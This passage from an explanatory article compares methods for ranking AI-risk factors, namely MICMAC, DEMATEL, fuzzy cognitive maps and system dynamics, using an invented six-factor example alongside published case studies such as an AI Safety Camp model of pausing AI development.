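where $I$ is the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The formula on the right is the matrix version of the rule that ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on adds up to 1. The endless sum has a finite total because each extra step multiplies the scores by about 4.49 and the division by 6 more than cancels this. Beyond the first few steps, each length of chain contributes about three quarters as much as the length before.

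Caldas and Perestrelo developed nearly the same calculation to fix MICMAC. They divide the matrix by slightly more than its largest row sum, which guarantees that the contributions of successive powers shrink, and add up the powers until the remainder is negligible. They had first tried treating influence like water in pipes, where the narrowest pipe limits the flow. That solved the problem of weak links but left out feedback.

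Adding up the rows of $T$ gives the influence scores in the last column below.

| Factor | Direct score | MICMAC, three steps | ISM | DEMATEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 6 | 113 | Tied | 3.79 |
| Compute | 5 | 108 | Tied | 3.52 |
| Competitive pressure | 5 | 102 | Tied | 3.35 |
| Talent | 5 | 80 | Tied | 2.80 |
| Regulation | 4 | 83 | Tied | 2.63 |
| Alignment progress | 2 | 42 | Tied | 1.40 |

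Under DEMATEL, talent again ranks above regulation, by about 6%. Its direct links give it a lead of 0.17, and two-step chains add 0.03. The longer chains together reduce that lead by only 0.03, because DEMATEL gives longer chains less weight. MICMAC ranks the factors on long chains alone, which leaves out the short chains where talent has the advantage.

This result depends on the divisor. Dividing by 6 is a convention, and any number above 4.49 would keep the sum finite. With 4.6, long chains fade so slowly that regulation moves just ahead of talent again. The divisor therefore determines how much a policy's distant effects count, and the panel does not choose it.

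DEMATEL users also subtract each factor's dependence from its influence to separate net causes from net effects. Talent scores by far the highest, at +2.03, followed by capability at +0.48 and compute at +0.43. But talent's influence alone is slightly below the average of 2.91, so the same calculation supports calling it either the system's main net cause or a factor with below-average influence.

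MICMAC and DEMATEL agree on everything else. Both rank capability first, compute second, competitive pressure third and alignment progress last. This agreement has some value because it means the top of the ranking doesn't depend on how fast influence fades. It isn't evidence that the panel was right to score capability's effect on competitive pressure as a 3.

### Which assumption suits AI?

None of the three methods bases its treatment of long chains on evidence about AI. ISM would suit a question about whether one factor could ever affect another, such as chip supply and alignment research, but it is a poor guide to where to spend money. MICMAC at a high power would suit a planner who is looking very far ahead and believes that influence passes undiminished from one factor to the next. DEMATEL, in which influence fades with each step, seems more natural for most policies, because something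 can interrupt the process at every stage. For example, more researchers may produce better alignment methods, which may lead to better rules, which may restrain the growth of compute.

It is also unsafe to assume that effects fade. Caldas and Perestrelo say that structural analysis applies only to systems in which effects dilute over time. Real systems can also amplify effects, they write, and then small errors in the scores can lead to enormous errors in the result. Because a panel's scores are always very imprecise, they consider this sort of analysis pointless for such systems.

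The loop from capability through competitive pressure to compute may be one of them. If each round of the race funds a larger one, the effect of an early push grows as it moves around the loop, and a method that shrinks it by a quarter at each step is wrong about the direction. If shortages of chips and electricity slow each round, it is reasonable to model the effect as fading. The matrix can't settle which is true, because a score of 3 has no unit that would let us calculate whether an effect is larger or smaller after a trip around the loop.

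### The first application: French nuclear energy

MICMAC came out of a failure of ordinary forecasting. In *Future memories*, Godet (2010) recalls starting work in 1971 as an econometrician at France's Atomic Energy Commission, modelling the country's long-term energy needs and the part nuclear power could play in meeting them. Godet soon concluded that forecasting was in crisis because models built on quantities alone neglected the projects and relative power of the people involved.

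In *Méthode de hiérarchisation des éléments d'un système*, Duperrin and Godet (1973) asked which factors might change the growth curves that forecasters had projected to the end of the century. Their worked example was nuclear energy in its social setting. Duperrin and Godet (1974) described the full procedure in *Prospective des systèmes*. They looked for factors from political, economic, technological, psychological, sociological and ecological points of view, and listed them in no order to avoid deciding in advance which were causes and which were results. They recommended filling in the matrix twice, once by asking what each factor influences and once by asking what influences it, and then studying the cells where the two versions differed, which is a useful check on a panel's consistency.

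Their matrix held only 0s and 1s, and they ranked factors by the diagonal of each of its powers, which counts the loops that pass through each factor. They reasoned that feedback keeps a system moving, so acting on a factor where many loops meet should have the widest effects. In general, they found that some factors that look secondary on direct links are very important once loops are counted. The ranking that later users know adds up rows instead of reading the diagonal.

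The choice of criterion strongly affects the ranking. If every score in the six-factor example becomes a 1, regulation ranks as the most important factor, with 14 loops of four steps, whereas later versions of the method place it fourth. Competitive pressure has 13 loops, alignment progress 12, capability 10, compute 8 and talent 3. A factor that nothing influences would score zero, even if it influenced everything else, since no loop could pass through it. Duperrin and Godet thought this case could not arise, because they found it impossible to imagine an event that no other event affects. But a driver, as later defined, has high influence and low dependence, and their first ranking pushed such factors towards the bottom.

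A joint group from the Atomic Energy Commission and the state electricity company, EDF, continued the nuclear work. In *Les scénarios du développement de l'énergie nucléaire à l'horizon 2000*, Duperrin, Godet and Puiseux used this work to try out a companion method that assigns probabilities to scenarios.

Nuclear power did fall short of the growth curves. According to Damian (1994), in *Sustainable Development*, more than three quarters of the nuclear capacity ordered worldwide up to 1993, excluding cancelled orders, was ordered before 1973. Damian calls public opposition the most visible cause of the decline. A deeper cause was the technology's complex public risks, which private companies had refused to bear from the start. Suitable sites were also becoming hard to find in several countries. France was an exception, getting 73% of its electricity from nuclear plants by 1993. In Damian's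 account, programmes held up best where the government organised the whole industry.

This history supports the decision to look beyond costs and demand, but Duperrin and Godet made that decision when they listed the factors, before any multiplication. To show that the multiplication helped, one would need to find factors that ranked low on direct links but high on loops and later proved decisive, and to check whether the factors that fell proved unimportant. The fate of the nuclear industry as a whole can't show that. France and the rest of the world also moved in opposite directions, so one could find some support for almost any ranking.

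Arcade and colleagues reproduce two rankings from the African Futures project, which scored 65 factors for an African country. The first ranking counts only direct links, and the second uses matrix multiplication to include indirect ones. Including indirect links raised "civil society's degree of expression" from 13th to 5th and the nature and quality of state intervention from 8th to 2nd, while the quality of economic infrastructure fell from 15th to 31st. These changes shift attention from physical assets to politics, but nine of the top ten factors on direct links stayed in the top ten.

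A study of the offshore oil industry led to more definite advice. *Prospective et aide à la décision*, from SEMA, the French consultancy that developed MICMAC further, describes a matrix of about a hundred factors in which technical factors were highly influential but also highly dependent on conditions outside the industry. SEMA concluded that companies should prepare to respond to outside demand, because new technology would not create it. Norwegian shipowners had thought it would, but SEMA argued that putting a fleet of drilling platforms on the market would not make offshore activity expand. SEMA treated the technical factors' high influence as a reason for caution because their dependence was also high.

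### What the method's authors concede

Duperrin and Godet, who built MICMAC, warned that false concepts remain false however rigorously one derives theorems from them, and that putting a problem into equations doesn't make it scientific. They admitted that their loop counts include the same factor several times when short loops combine into longer ones. This favours factors in short loops, which they found acceptable because long loops affect the system less. They also called the matrix a freeze-frame from a film. They wrote that a proper analysis would need a separate matrix for every state the system could be in, and would have to measure the strength of each link.

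The 1-to-3 scale supplied the missing strength scores, but the school later put less emphasis on them. Arcade and colleagues argue from experience that knowing which links exist matters more than knowing exactly how strong they are, especially in a complicated network. This does not hold in the six-factor example. When every score is reduced to 1, capability, compute and regulation tie for first place at three steps, and talent falls to last, below alignment progress. A matrix of 70 factors may be less sensitive because errors in many scores can partly cancel out, but a short list of AI risk factors would not benefit from this.

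Arcade and colleagues also warn that the results depend heavily on who takes part, and that dominant specialists can bias them. They recommend a team from many disciplines and a steering committee to check the list. They accept that even with these safeguards, a group can agree and still be wrong.

Arcade and colleagues still see finding the essential factors as the method's purpose. They also defend it for the discussion it requires, because filling in the matrix gives the group a shared understanding of the system and leads it to ask some questions it would probably have overlooked. SEMA likewise presents the matrix as a common language for a working group. Broussolle advises readers not to take the results literally and to use them only to guide their thinking, because they prompt questions that would not have come up otherwise.

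This defence has some merit. When Caldas and Perestrelo applied structural analysis to farming in two Portuguese municipalities, economists, sociologists, forestry engineers and analysts met 12 times, for about 45 hours in all, to agree on 43 factors and discuss how they were related. People who spend that long discussing how factors influence one another will probably understand each other's assumptions better, whatever the matrix shows. That could be worth the time for AI, where chip specialists, safety researchers and regulators seldom work together on the same problem.

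But this defence needs to be tested by checking whether participants later make better decisions than people who spent the same hours talking without a matrix. The benefit is also limited to participants. A minister who receives only the finished chart, with capability at the top, gets the group's consensus without the arguments behind it. Godet later said that a very strong consensus among experts should itself arouse suspicion, but that this unfortunately doesn't reveal which minority view is correct.

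## Signed influence: fuzzy cognitive maps

An influence score doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative, so a minister who learns that regulation scores 4 still doesn't know whether stricter rules would help or hinder alignment research. Some advice on AI risk has the same gap. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists causal mapping among the ways to manage risks from general-purpose AI, and suggests that factors with more outgoing arrows may be "especially crucial", regardless of whether those arrows represent positive or negative effects.

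Fuzzy cognitive maps record whether each influence is positive or negative. Bart Kosko introduced them in 1986, building on the cognitive maps that political scientist Robert Axelrod had used to represent causal beliefs. Kosko's first published example concerned peace in the Middle East. *The Agentic Leash* (Panda, Adigun and Kosko, 2026) reports that he based it on his own reading of a 1982 newspaper column by Henry Kissinger, not on the judgments of a panel.

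### How a map runs

Each factor has a value, usually between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present). Each arrow has a weight between −1 and +1. A positive weight means that more of the first factor leads to more of the second, and a negative weight means that it leads to less. At every step, the analyst updates all the values at once:

$$A_j(t+1) = f\left(\sum_i A_i(t)\, w_{ij}\right)$$

Here $A_i(t)$ is the value of factor *i* at step *t*, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its arrow to factor *j*. The squashing function $f$ keeps the sum within the permitted range, so the values can't grow without limit. The simplest version switches a factor on if the sum is above a threshold and off otherwise. A common alternative is the S-shaped sigmoid, $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-\lambda x})$, where λ sets the steepness. The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, has a similar shape but runs from −1 to +1, with 0 as a neutral level.

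The update rule also varies. *FCMpy* (2021) describes a software package for these maps. The package offers Kosko's rule, a second rule that adds each factor's own previous value to the sum, and a third that treats 0.5 as neutral.

The analyst repeats the update until a pattern appears. If the values stop changing, the map has reached a fixed point. If the map keeps repeating the same series of states, it is in a limit cycle. In an AI map, a cycle might mean that advances in capability lead to new rules, the rules slow those advances, and governments then relax the rules because the danger seems smaller. If the values never settle or repeat, the map is chaotic. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2021) notes that the tanh function can produce chaos but on/off functions can't. This is because on/off factors have a limited number of possible states. Six of them have only 2⁶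 = 64, so the map must return to an earlier state within 64 steps and then repeat itself.

A step has no fixed length in months or years, and fast and slow influences both take effect at the next step. This is a serious limitation for planning.

### Does regulation help alignment progress?

Dividing each score by 3 and giving it a positive or negative sign turns the six-factor matrix into a signed map. Three weights are negative in this version. Regulation reduces compute (−2/3) and competitive pressure (−1/3), and competitive pressure reduces regulation (−2/3) because governments fear falling behind. All the others are positive.

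If we leave out the squashing function for now, the effect along a chain is the product of its weights, so it is negative when the chain has an odd number of negative links. Eight chains of up to three steps lead from regulation to alignment progress.

| Route from regulation to alignment progress | Steps | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | +9/27 |
| Compute | 2 | −6/27 |
| Compute, capability | 3 | −6/27 |
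| Competitive pressure, talent | 3 | −3/27 |
| Competitive pressure, compute | 3 | −2/27 |
| Competitive pressure, regulation | 3 | +2/27 |
| Alignment progress, capability | 3 | +1/27 |
| Alignment progress, regulation | 3 | +1/27 |

The direct effect of stricter rules on alignment progress is +1/3. The only two-step chain contributes −2/9, because less compute means fewer safety experiments, and this lowers the total to +1/9. The three-step chains add up to −7/27, which brings the total to −4/27, so on this count stricter rules slow alignment progress overall.

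MICMAC would count all of these chains as influence. In the panel's original scores, regulation's influence on alignment progress is 1 at one step, 2 at two steps and 15 at three. A planner who wants to help alignment research could take the 15 as a reason to regulate, even though most of it comes from chains that hold that research back.

The negative total follows from the invented weights and is not evidence about real AI regulation. If the panel had scored regulation's direct effect on alignment progress as 2 instead of 1, the three-step total would be +11/27. If instead the link from regulation to compute were positive (+2/3), as it might be where chip restrictions backfire, the total would rise even more, to +20/27.

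Stopping at three steps is also arbitrary. Chains of four and five steps contribute about −0.42 and −0.46, and the contributions of longer chains keep growing slowly in magnitude, so the sum never converges. This is one reason to use a squashing function.

### Holding a policy in place

To simulate a policy, the analyst holds one factor at a chosen value by resetting it after every update, and runs the rest of the map to its end state. The analyst then repeats the run with the factor held at a different value. The difference between the two end states is the map's estimate of the policy's effect.

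The table below compares no regulation with full regulation. The first two columns use a sigmoid with a steepness of 1. The third uses tanh, with every factor except regulation starting at neutral. With no regulation, the tanh map would stay at 0 throughout.

| Factor | Sigmoid, regulation at 0 | Sigmoid, regulation at 1 | Tanh, regulation at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.62 | 0.44 | −0.85 |
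| Talent | 0.56 | 0.55 | −0.29 |
| Alignment progress | 0.74 | 0.78 | −0.48 |
| Competitive pressure | 0.73 | 0.64 | −0.90 |
| Capability | 0.78 | 0.74 | −0.84 |

For the same factors, arrows and weights, regulation raises alignment progress slightly with the sigmoid but lowers it a great deal with tanh.

The main reason is that the two curves pass on different shares of a change. At a steepness of 1, the sigmoid passes on at most a quarter of a small change at each link, so a direct effect shrinks to a quarter of its weight or less and a three-step effect to 1/64 or less. The direct benefit of regulation remains, but the harm through longer chains almost disappears. Tanh can pass on nearly all of a small change. It also lets factors fall below neutral, which reverses their effect on their targets, so scarce compute sets alignment research back instead of just helping it less.

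A steeper sigmoid hides the effect. With λ = 5, alignment progress ends above 0.999 with or without regulation, so a minister would see no reason to prefer either option.

Holding regulation at 1 also assumes that nothing can weaken it. The map contains an arrow from competitive pressure to regulation, but this arrow has no effect in the simulation, so companies and governments worried about competition can never loosen the rules. This may be the least realistic assumption in the exercise for a law that depends on continued political support.

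### The Humber bio-based economy

Researchers have seen the same sensitivity with a real panel. The best-documented policy case is outside AI, in the industrial region around the Humber estuary in England. In *Participatory Development and Analysis of a Fuzzy Cognitive Map* (2013), Penn, Knight and colleagues worked with 11 people from industry, local authorities and non-governmental organisations. In a one-day workshop, the group chose 16 factors affecting a switch from fossil fuels to bio-based products, drew the arrows between them, and rated each arrow as weak, medium or strong.

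Two outside factors drove the map. International instability encouraged governments to support domestic energy, and the price of fossil fuel affected whether bio-based energy could compete. When Penn and colleagues reversed the signs of the arrows leaving these two factors, bio-based energy production fell from near the top of the ranking to the bottom. An unsigned matrix would have been the same before and after the reversal.

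They then showed the map to a second group, mostly local environmental managers, which overlapped only modestly with the first. Nobody suggested removing an arrow, but people suggested many different additions. Most agreed on a link from international instability to fossil fuel prices. Many also described two possible futures for land use, one with locally grown raw material for the bio-based industry and one with imported material.

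Penn and colleagues ran the maps with a linear function, which adds up the inputs without bounding the total, and again with a sigmoid. Finance ranked 13th with the linear function and 3rd with the sigmoid. In both land-use scenarios, the supply of raw material increased under the sigmoid but fell or stayed the same under the linear function. Penn and colleagues concluded that the choice of function could matter as much as the choice of scenario, or more. One problem was that linear values could become negative. A negative amount of land multiplied by a negative arrow became a positive influence, which the participants probably had not intended.

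Five factors in the original map stayed in the top seven under both functions: bio-based energy production, by-products, raw material supply, competitiveness and jobs. Penn and colleagues reasonably treat this agreement as a test of robustness and call these factors the most important. But the ranking orders factors by their value at the end of the run, and a factor can end high because other factors raise it. Jobs and by-products were results of energy production in this map. The high rank of jobs therefore doesn't mean that subsidising them would have changed the rest of the system, so even this robust ranking is a poor guide to where a council should intervene.

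Land availability ranked low under both functions, although it was highly controversial in the region. Penn and colleagues say this could reveal a fault in the model or in the participants' view of the system. The map can't show which. They value the map mainly as a way for people to see what their beliefs imply, and suggest that participants choose a function for each arrow as well as its strength.

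### When the starting values matter

Many users enter a policy only as a starting value and then let it change, which can make the simulation pointless. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* (2026) reports a test of 10,000 random maps with between 2 and 20 factors, each run from 100 different starting points. With a sigmoid of steepness 1, the default in the field, each map reached the same end state from every starting point, so entering a strict law as a starting value would give the same result as entering no law.

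The six-factor example has this property too. One theorem in the review guarantees a single fixed point if the square root of the sum of the squared weights is less than 4/λ. Here that root is 2.47, so the guarantee holds for any steepness λ up to about 1.6. Holding regulation fixed avoids the problem because it changes the map's inputs at every step.

With tanh, the result can depend on the starting point. If regulation stays at 0, alignment progress rises to +0.49 when the other factors start slightly above neutral and falls to −0.49 when they start slightly below. Full regulation takes alignment progress to −0.48 from either start, so the same policy looks very harmful in the first case and slightly helpful in the second.

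The review recommends a rule that mixes each factor's initial value into every update, which ensures that different starting points never lead to the same fixed point. The rule therefore keeps scenarios distinguishable even if the early state of the AI industry has no lasting effect. Whether it has one is a factual question, which modelers shouldn't settle through their choice of update rule.

Starting values also affect how to read a map's headline result. *Beyond DAGs* (Osoba and Kosko, 2019) applied the method to conflict between the United States and China, using Graham Allison's idea of a "Thucydides trap" between a rising power and an established one. In its map, nearly 80% of the input scenarios led to war-like conflict. That figure treats all possible inputs as equally likely, so it would be the probability of war only if real starting conditions were also equally likely and the map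 was correct.

### Maps about AI

There appears to be no published fuzzy cognitive map of advanced AI risk built by a panel of experts. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019) suggested that the method might help chart technical routes to human-level AI. Later work on AI has mostly had narrower aims. *Evaluating Reliability Metrics of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* combines a literature review, interviews with health professionals and a statistical model to map what makes medical AI reliable. *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2023) applies the technique to bias in data.

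A language model, rather than a human panel, produced the map that comes closest to a general account of AI's effects. Panda and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a newspaper essay on ChatGPT by Kissinger and two co-authors. The model listed the nouns, kept those that could rise or fall and had causal links to others, and looked for wording that supported an arrow between each pair. It had to quote the text as evidence. The map had 15 factors, including the use of generative AI, human knowledge, misinformation and ethical leadership.

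The map settled into a four-step cycle in which the use of AI rose and fell. Wide use increased knowledge and helped leaders govern ethically, but then misinformation spread as people trusted systems they did not understand. Generative AI then became widely used again, but without ethical leadership. Panda and colleagues argue that the essay's causal claims implied this cycle, although the essay never described it.

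They also compared the method with a human reader on a single paragraph about AI hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The person's map had four factors and five arrows, and Gemini's had five factors and six arrows. On the four factors they shared, both maps reached the same two-step cycle. This is encouraging evidence that a language model can extract an argument from a short text, but it doesn't show that the argument is true. A cycle derived from one essay gives governments little reason to expect AI use to rise and fall in waves.

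### Merging several people's maps

Panel members often draw different maps. *Systems Theoretic Techniques for Modeling, Control, and Decision Support* (2010) notes that experts on the same problem can disagree about the signs, the weights, and which factors belong. The standard solution is to expand each expert's matrix to include every factor on any of the maps, fill the added rows and columns with zeros, and take a weighted average of the matrices.

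Averaging experts' weights can produce a map that none of them believes. Suppose one expert gives the link from regulation to compute a weight of −2/3 and another gives it +2/3. The average is 0, which removes the link, although neither expert thinks the effect is zero. In the unsquashed example, regulation's three-step effect on alignment progress then becomes +8/27. The merged map supports regulation because the two experts disagreed about its effect on compute.

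Such disagreements are likely to matter for advanced AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, found that podcast guests with different views on existential risk from AI disagreed mainly about forecasts and about causes, which are what the arrows represent.

Filling gaps with zeros has a similar effect. Panda and colleagues also had ChatGPT 4.1 map the Kissinger essay under the same instructions as Gemini, and it produced 20 factors. The merged map had 24 factors, only 11 of which appeared in both original maps. With equal weighting, every arrow to or from one of the other 13 lost half its strength, because a factor's absence from one map was treated as having no effect. The merged map had a new two-step cycle that alternated between human knowledge and human understanding. Panda and colleagues see such new end states as a better approximation of the underlying system,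 but they had no observations of that system to test this.

In *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026) tried a different weighting. They made seven artificial experts by randomly altering a 13-factor map of stroke risk. Some of these maps settled at fixed points, while others could enter cycles of two to five steps. The equally weighted average of the seven maps had two fixed points and two cycles of its own, besides the trivial state with every factor off.

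Their alternative compares an adjusted version of each expert's map with the combined map, and gives more weight to experts whose predictions differ most from the group's. In one test, an expert who began with half the total weight ended with between 8% and 13%, depending on the question. This keeps a well-informed minority's views from being lost in the average, but it would also give more weight to a panellist who had got a sign wrong. Because the seven experts in the test were random variations on one map, it can't show which would happen more often with real people.

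## Stocks, delays and feedback: system dynamics

Unlike fuzzy cognitive maps, system dynamics represents how long changes take, so it can show whether a new rule would take effect before or after the next generation of AI models. The analyst writes an equation for how fast each quantity changes, and a computer adds up the changes over simulated months or years.

### Stocks and flows

A stock is a quantity that builds up or drains away over time. A flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves a stock. *A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) describes stocks as the state of a system and flows as its activity.

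In the six-factor example, the chips installed in data centres are a stock. Purchases flow in, and worn-out or obsolete chips flow out. Talent and the rules in force are also stocks. Competitive pressure is harder to treat as a stock, because it can jump on the day a rival releases a better model. The influence matrix represents all of these factors with the same kind of row.

Governments often act on flows when they want to change a stock. In an invented example, a country has 100,000 AI chips, buys 50,000 a year, and retires a fifth of its stock each year. A foreign export rule then halves its purchases.

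| | Chips without the rule | Chips with the rule | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 130,000 | 105,000 | 19% |
| After 5 years | 201,000 | 117,000 | 42% |
| Long run | 250,000 | 125,000 | 50% |

The rule's effect on compute more than doubles between the first year and the fifth, although the rule stays the same. The stock of chips keeps growing under the rule, so an official who only counted chips might think it had failed. A panel scoring regulation's influence on compute would have only one cell for an effect that changes over time.

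### Loops, delays and shifting influence

A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, as in the loop from capability to competitive pressure to compute and back to capability. A balancing loop counteracts a change. For example, if greater capability leads to stricter rules that restrict compute, capability grows more slowly.

When a balancing loop contains a delay, its correction responds to conditions that have already changed, so it can arrive too late or continue for too long. Ford distinguishes material delays, in which things take time to move through a process, from information delays, in which perceptions or beliefs adjust gradually. A doctoral programme creates a material delay in the supply of researchers, while slow public recognition of a harm is an information delay.

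The balance between loops can also shift during a single run. Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019), in *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, developed a way to measure this. For each link, they calculate what share of the change in the target came from the change in the source. If *z* = 2*x* + *y*, and *x* rises by 2 while *y* rises by 1, then *z* rises by 5 and *x* accounts for four fifths of the rise. They multiply these shares, with their signs, around a loop to get its score, then compare it with the scores of the other loops.

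One test of the method used a standard model of how a new product spreads among a million people, starting with one user. Users recruit new users by word of mouth, which is a reinforcing loop. But each new user leaves one fewer person to recruit, which is a balancing loop. Early on, the reinforcing loop accounted for all of the change. Its share fell to about 54% by year 9.5, 49% an eighth of a year later, and zero by year 15. The balancing loop became dominant when about half the market had adopted the product.

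The equations and settings stayed the same throughout. If a panel were asked how strongly existing users influence adoption, there would therefore be no single correct answer. A race between AI developers could develop similarly, with growth leading to more growth while chips and electricity are plentiful and slowing when they run short. A simulation can include both phases, but the matrix could not.

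These loop scores don't measure what a policy would achieve. A variable that isn't changing scores zero, even if its level affects everything else. For example, a stable licensing law would score zero even if it were the only thing preventing a race. Schoenberg and colleagues describe an older method that comes closer, because it measures how much a loop's strength alters the system's pattern of growth or oscillation. They note that it can identify leverage points only if the model represents the system accurately.

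### A model of pausing AI

A 2026 team at AI Safety Camp, an online programme of three-month research projects, built a system dynamics model of how governments might come to pause AI development. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, describes the model and how they made it.

The team's first attempts failed because they produced detailed subsystems that didn't fit together. The team then wrote plain-English accounts of the main feedback loops. Half the team checked these against published research while the other half turned them into diagrams, and they wrote equations only after that. Each account had to concern limits on AI capability, and a factor could enter the model only if it helped complete a loop in one of the accounts.

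The model has three nested layers. The first, reality, contains the technical and market forces that drive AI development. These feed into perception, which covers present harms and expected future ones. Perception feeds into response, where industry influence, activism and public concern shape national and international regulation. Regulation then feeds back into reality by limiting development.

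| Main loop | How it works |
|---|---|
| Capability growth | Each advance provides better tools and attracts investment, which speeds up the next advance |
| Safety research | More advanced models help safety researchers, but safety also competes with capability work |
| Harm and regulation | Present harms and the risk of losing control cause public grievance, which leads to rules that slow capability |
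| Political struggle | Activists speed up the conversion of harm into regulation, and vested interests obstruct it |

An influence matrix cannot represent the first loop because its diagonal stays empty. The model also includes a regulatory capture loop, in which AI growth makes the economy more dependent on AI, the industry lobbies against a pause, and growth continues. Voluntary safety commitments can strengthen this loop by making binding rules seem less necessary.

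To simplify the mathematics, the team scaled every quantity from 0 to 1. A capability of 1 means full artificial general intelligence, and the team says many of the model's assumptions break down there. This is a weakness in a model about pausing AI, because it becomes least reliable near the point where a pause would matter most. It is also unclear what a capability of 0.5 would look like in practice.

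The scale also turns major incidents, which happen at unpredictable times, into an average "incident rate" in the model. A 10% yearly chance of a disaster and a steady series of small harms could therefore have the same value. Their political effects may be very different, because one disaster can produce a law within months, while people get used to the small harms.

Users can adjust selected parameters to match their own beliefs and see how the results change. The team designed these settings mainly for activists and policymakers. More determined users can edit the other values directly.

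### Speed, transparency and lost signals

WillPetillo and colleagues conclude that the speed and transparency of incident response are among the governance variables with the highest leverage in the model. They reason that visible incidents can disrupt several forms of regulatory capture at once. They also point out that there are many steps between an AI advance and a new rule, each with some loss and delay. They argue that even a seemingly weak transparency law could be important if it greatly sped up the government's response to a later incident.

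If a path has five steps and each passes on 80% of the signal, only about a third (0.8⁵) gets through. The team therefore argues that something must amplify the signal to offset the losses. For example, the public might react more strongly to an incident than its direct harm would justify, or politicians might act before voters demand it.

Amplification is also risky, because a public that overreacts to an incident may demand rules against that kind of incident even if another kind is more dangerous. To use this finding, a government would need to know whether the signal was accurate, as well as how much of it got through.

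### Capacity against its limiter

The team also built a much smaller model of what it takes to stop a process that feeds on itself. It has a growing capacity, *C*, and a limiter, *L*, which can stand for AI capability and regulation. Two equations reproduce the behaviour the team reports:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = a(C-L), \qquad \frac{dL}{dt} = b(C-L)$$

The gap between capacity and limiter drives both. The number *a* sets how fast the gap speeds up capacity, and *b* sets how fast the gap turns into new limits. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap itself changes at a rate of *a* − *b*:

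$$\frac{d(C-L)}{dt} = (a-b)(C-L)$$

If *b* is smaller than *a*, the gap widens and capacity grows exponentially. If they are equal, the gap stays constant and capacity grows in a straight line. If *b* is larger, the gap closes and capacity levels off. The team reports that the ratio of *b* to *a* determines which of these happens. The starting gap and the absolute speeds change only the scale of the graph.

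If *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.75 and the starting gap is 1, the gap halves about every 2.8 units of time. Capacity rises by a total of *a*/(*b* − *a*) = 0.5/0.25 = 2, while the limiter rises by 3 and catches up. But *b* stands for the whole political path from harm to regulation. If a step on that path weakens the response by a further third, *b* falls to 0.5, equal to *a*, and capacity never levels off.

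Levelling off doesn't guarantee safety either, because capacity may pass a dangerous level first. The table keeps *a* at 0.5 and varies only *b*.

| Limiter's response, *b* | Total rise in capacity |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 2 |
| 1.00 | 1 |
| 1.50 | 0.5 |

This is a simple sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a model's results change when its settings change. Raising *b* from 0.55 to 0.60 avoids 5 units of growth, while raising it from 1.00 to 1.50 avoids only half a unit. Speeding up regulation therefore has far more effect when it is barely keeping up than when it is already well ahead, a difference that a single influence score for regulation would hide.

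The same test can compare two policies. Starting from *b* = 0.75, raising *b* by 0.1 reduces the total rise from 2 to 1.43. Lowering *a* by 0.1 instead reduces it to 1.14. In this model, slowing development reduces the rise slightly more than speeding up regulation by the same amount, but the equations don't include how hard either change would be to achieve.

These equations have no delay. Suppose instead that the limiter responds to the gap as it was some time earlier, and does nothing until that time has passed. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.75, a delay of one unit raises the peak increase in capacity from 2 to about 2.4, and a delay of two units raises it to about 7.4. Once the delay exceeds about 1.5 units, the system oscillates with ever larger swings and never settles, even though *b* is still larger than *a*. In the equations, capacity falls after each peak, but real AI capability might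 not, so the first peak matters most.

With a delay, the outcome depends not only on the ratio of *b* to *a* but also on how long the delay is relative to the speed of growth. This supports the team's emphasis on fast responses better than the small model without delays does. If nothing restrained it, the gap in this example would double every 1.4 units. A two-year legislative process would be dangerously slow if the gap doubled every 18 months, but might be good enough if doubling took ten years.

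### How far to trust the leverage claim

Ford defines a high-leverage point as a part of a system where small changes can have a very large impact. Finding such a point in a simulation therefore requires a sensitivity analysis. The AI Safety Camp team did not run one on its full model, citing limits on time and tools, and calls it the natural next step. Until someone runs that analysis, the claim about incident response rests mostly on the diagram, where incidents connect to many mechanisms. Relying on the diagram in this way is close to giving a factor a high influence score because it has many outgoing arrows.

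The team also reconsidered the model's logic when it gave a result they found implausible. This is a sensible way to catch errors, especially where there are no data to fit, but it makes the builders less likely to learn from the model that their expectations are wrong. Forrester's urban model was valuable partly because its result about low-income housing went against what most people expected. A team that revised its equations whenever the output looked wrong might have removed that result.

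Critics often say that such models create false confidence by putting precise numbers on poorly understood ideas. WillPetillo and colleagues reply that having to specify a number made them notice assumptions they had never examined, and that their list of known unknowns grew as they worked. They regard the explicit causal structure as the main product, and the simulation output mainly as a check on its consistency.

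As with the discussions behind a MICMAC matrix, this benefit goes mainly to the people who take part. The adjustable settings extend it somewhat to other users, who can change an assumption and see how the curve changes, but they can't use a slider to test an assumption built into the model's structure.

### Deriving influence from incentives

In an influence matrix or the AI Safety Camp model, the builders decide how strongly one factor acts on another. Economists often derive that influence from what each actor wants and can do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) does this for companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival.

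If a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of companies, the expected value of achieving AGI becomes negative for the companies themselves, yet they continue to race. Dziuda, in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), explains that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

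The effect of extra resources on risk depends on the same critical number of companies. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. When there are few companies, extra resources can also lower the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives, because developers can do more safety work alongside capability work. Above the critical number, extra resources raise that risk. An arrow from compute to risk would therefore need a negative sign in one market and a positive sign in another, and a map that gives each arrow one fixed sign can't show both.

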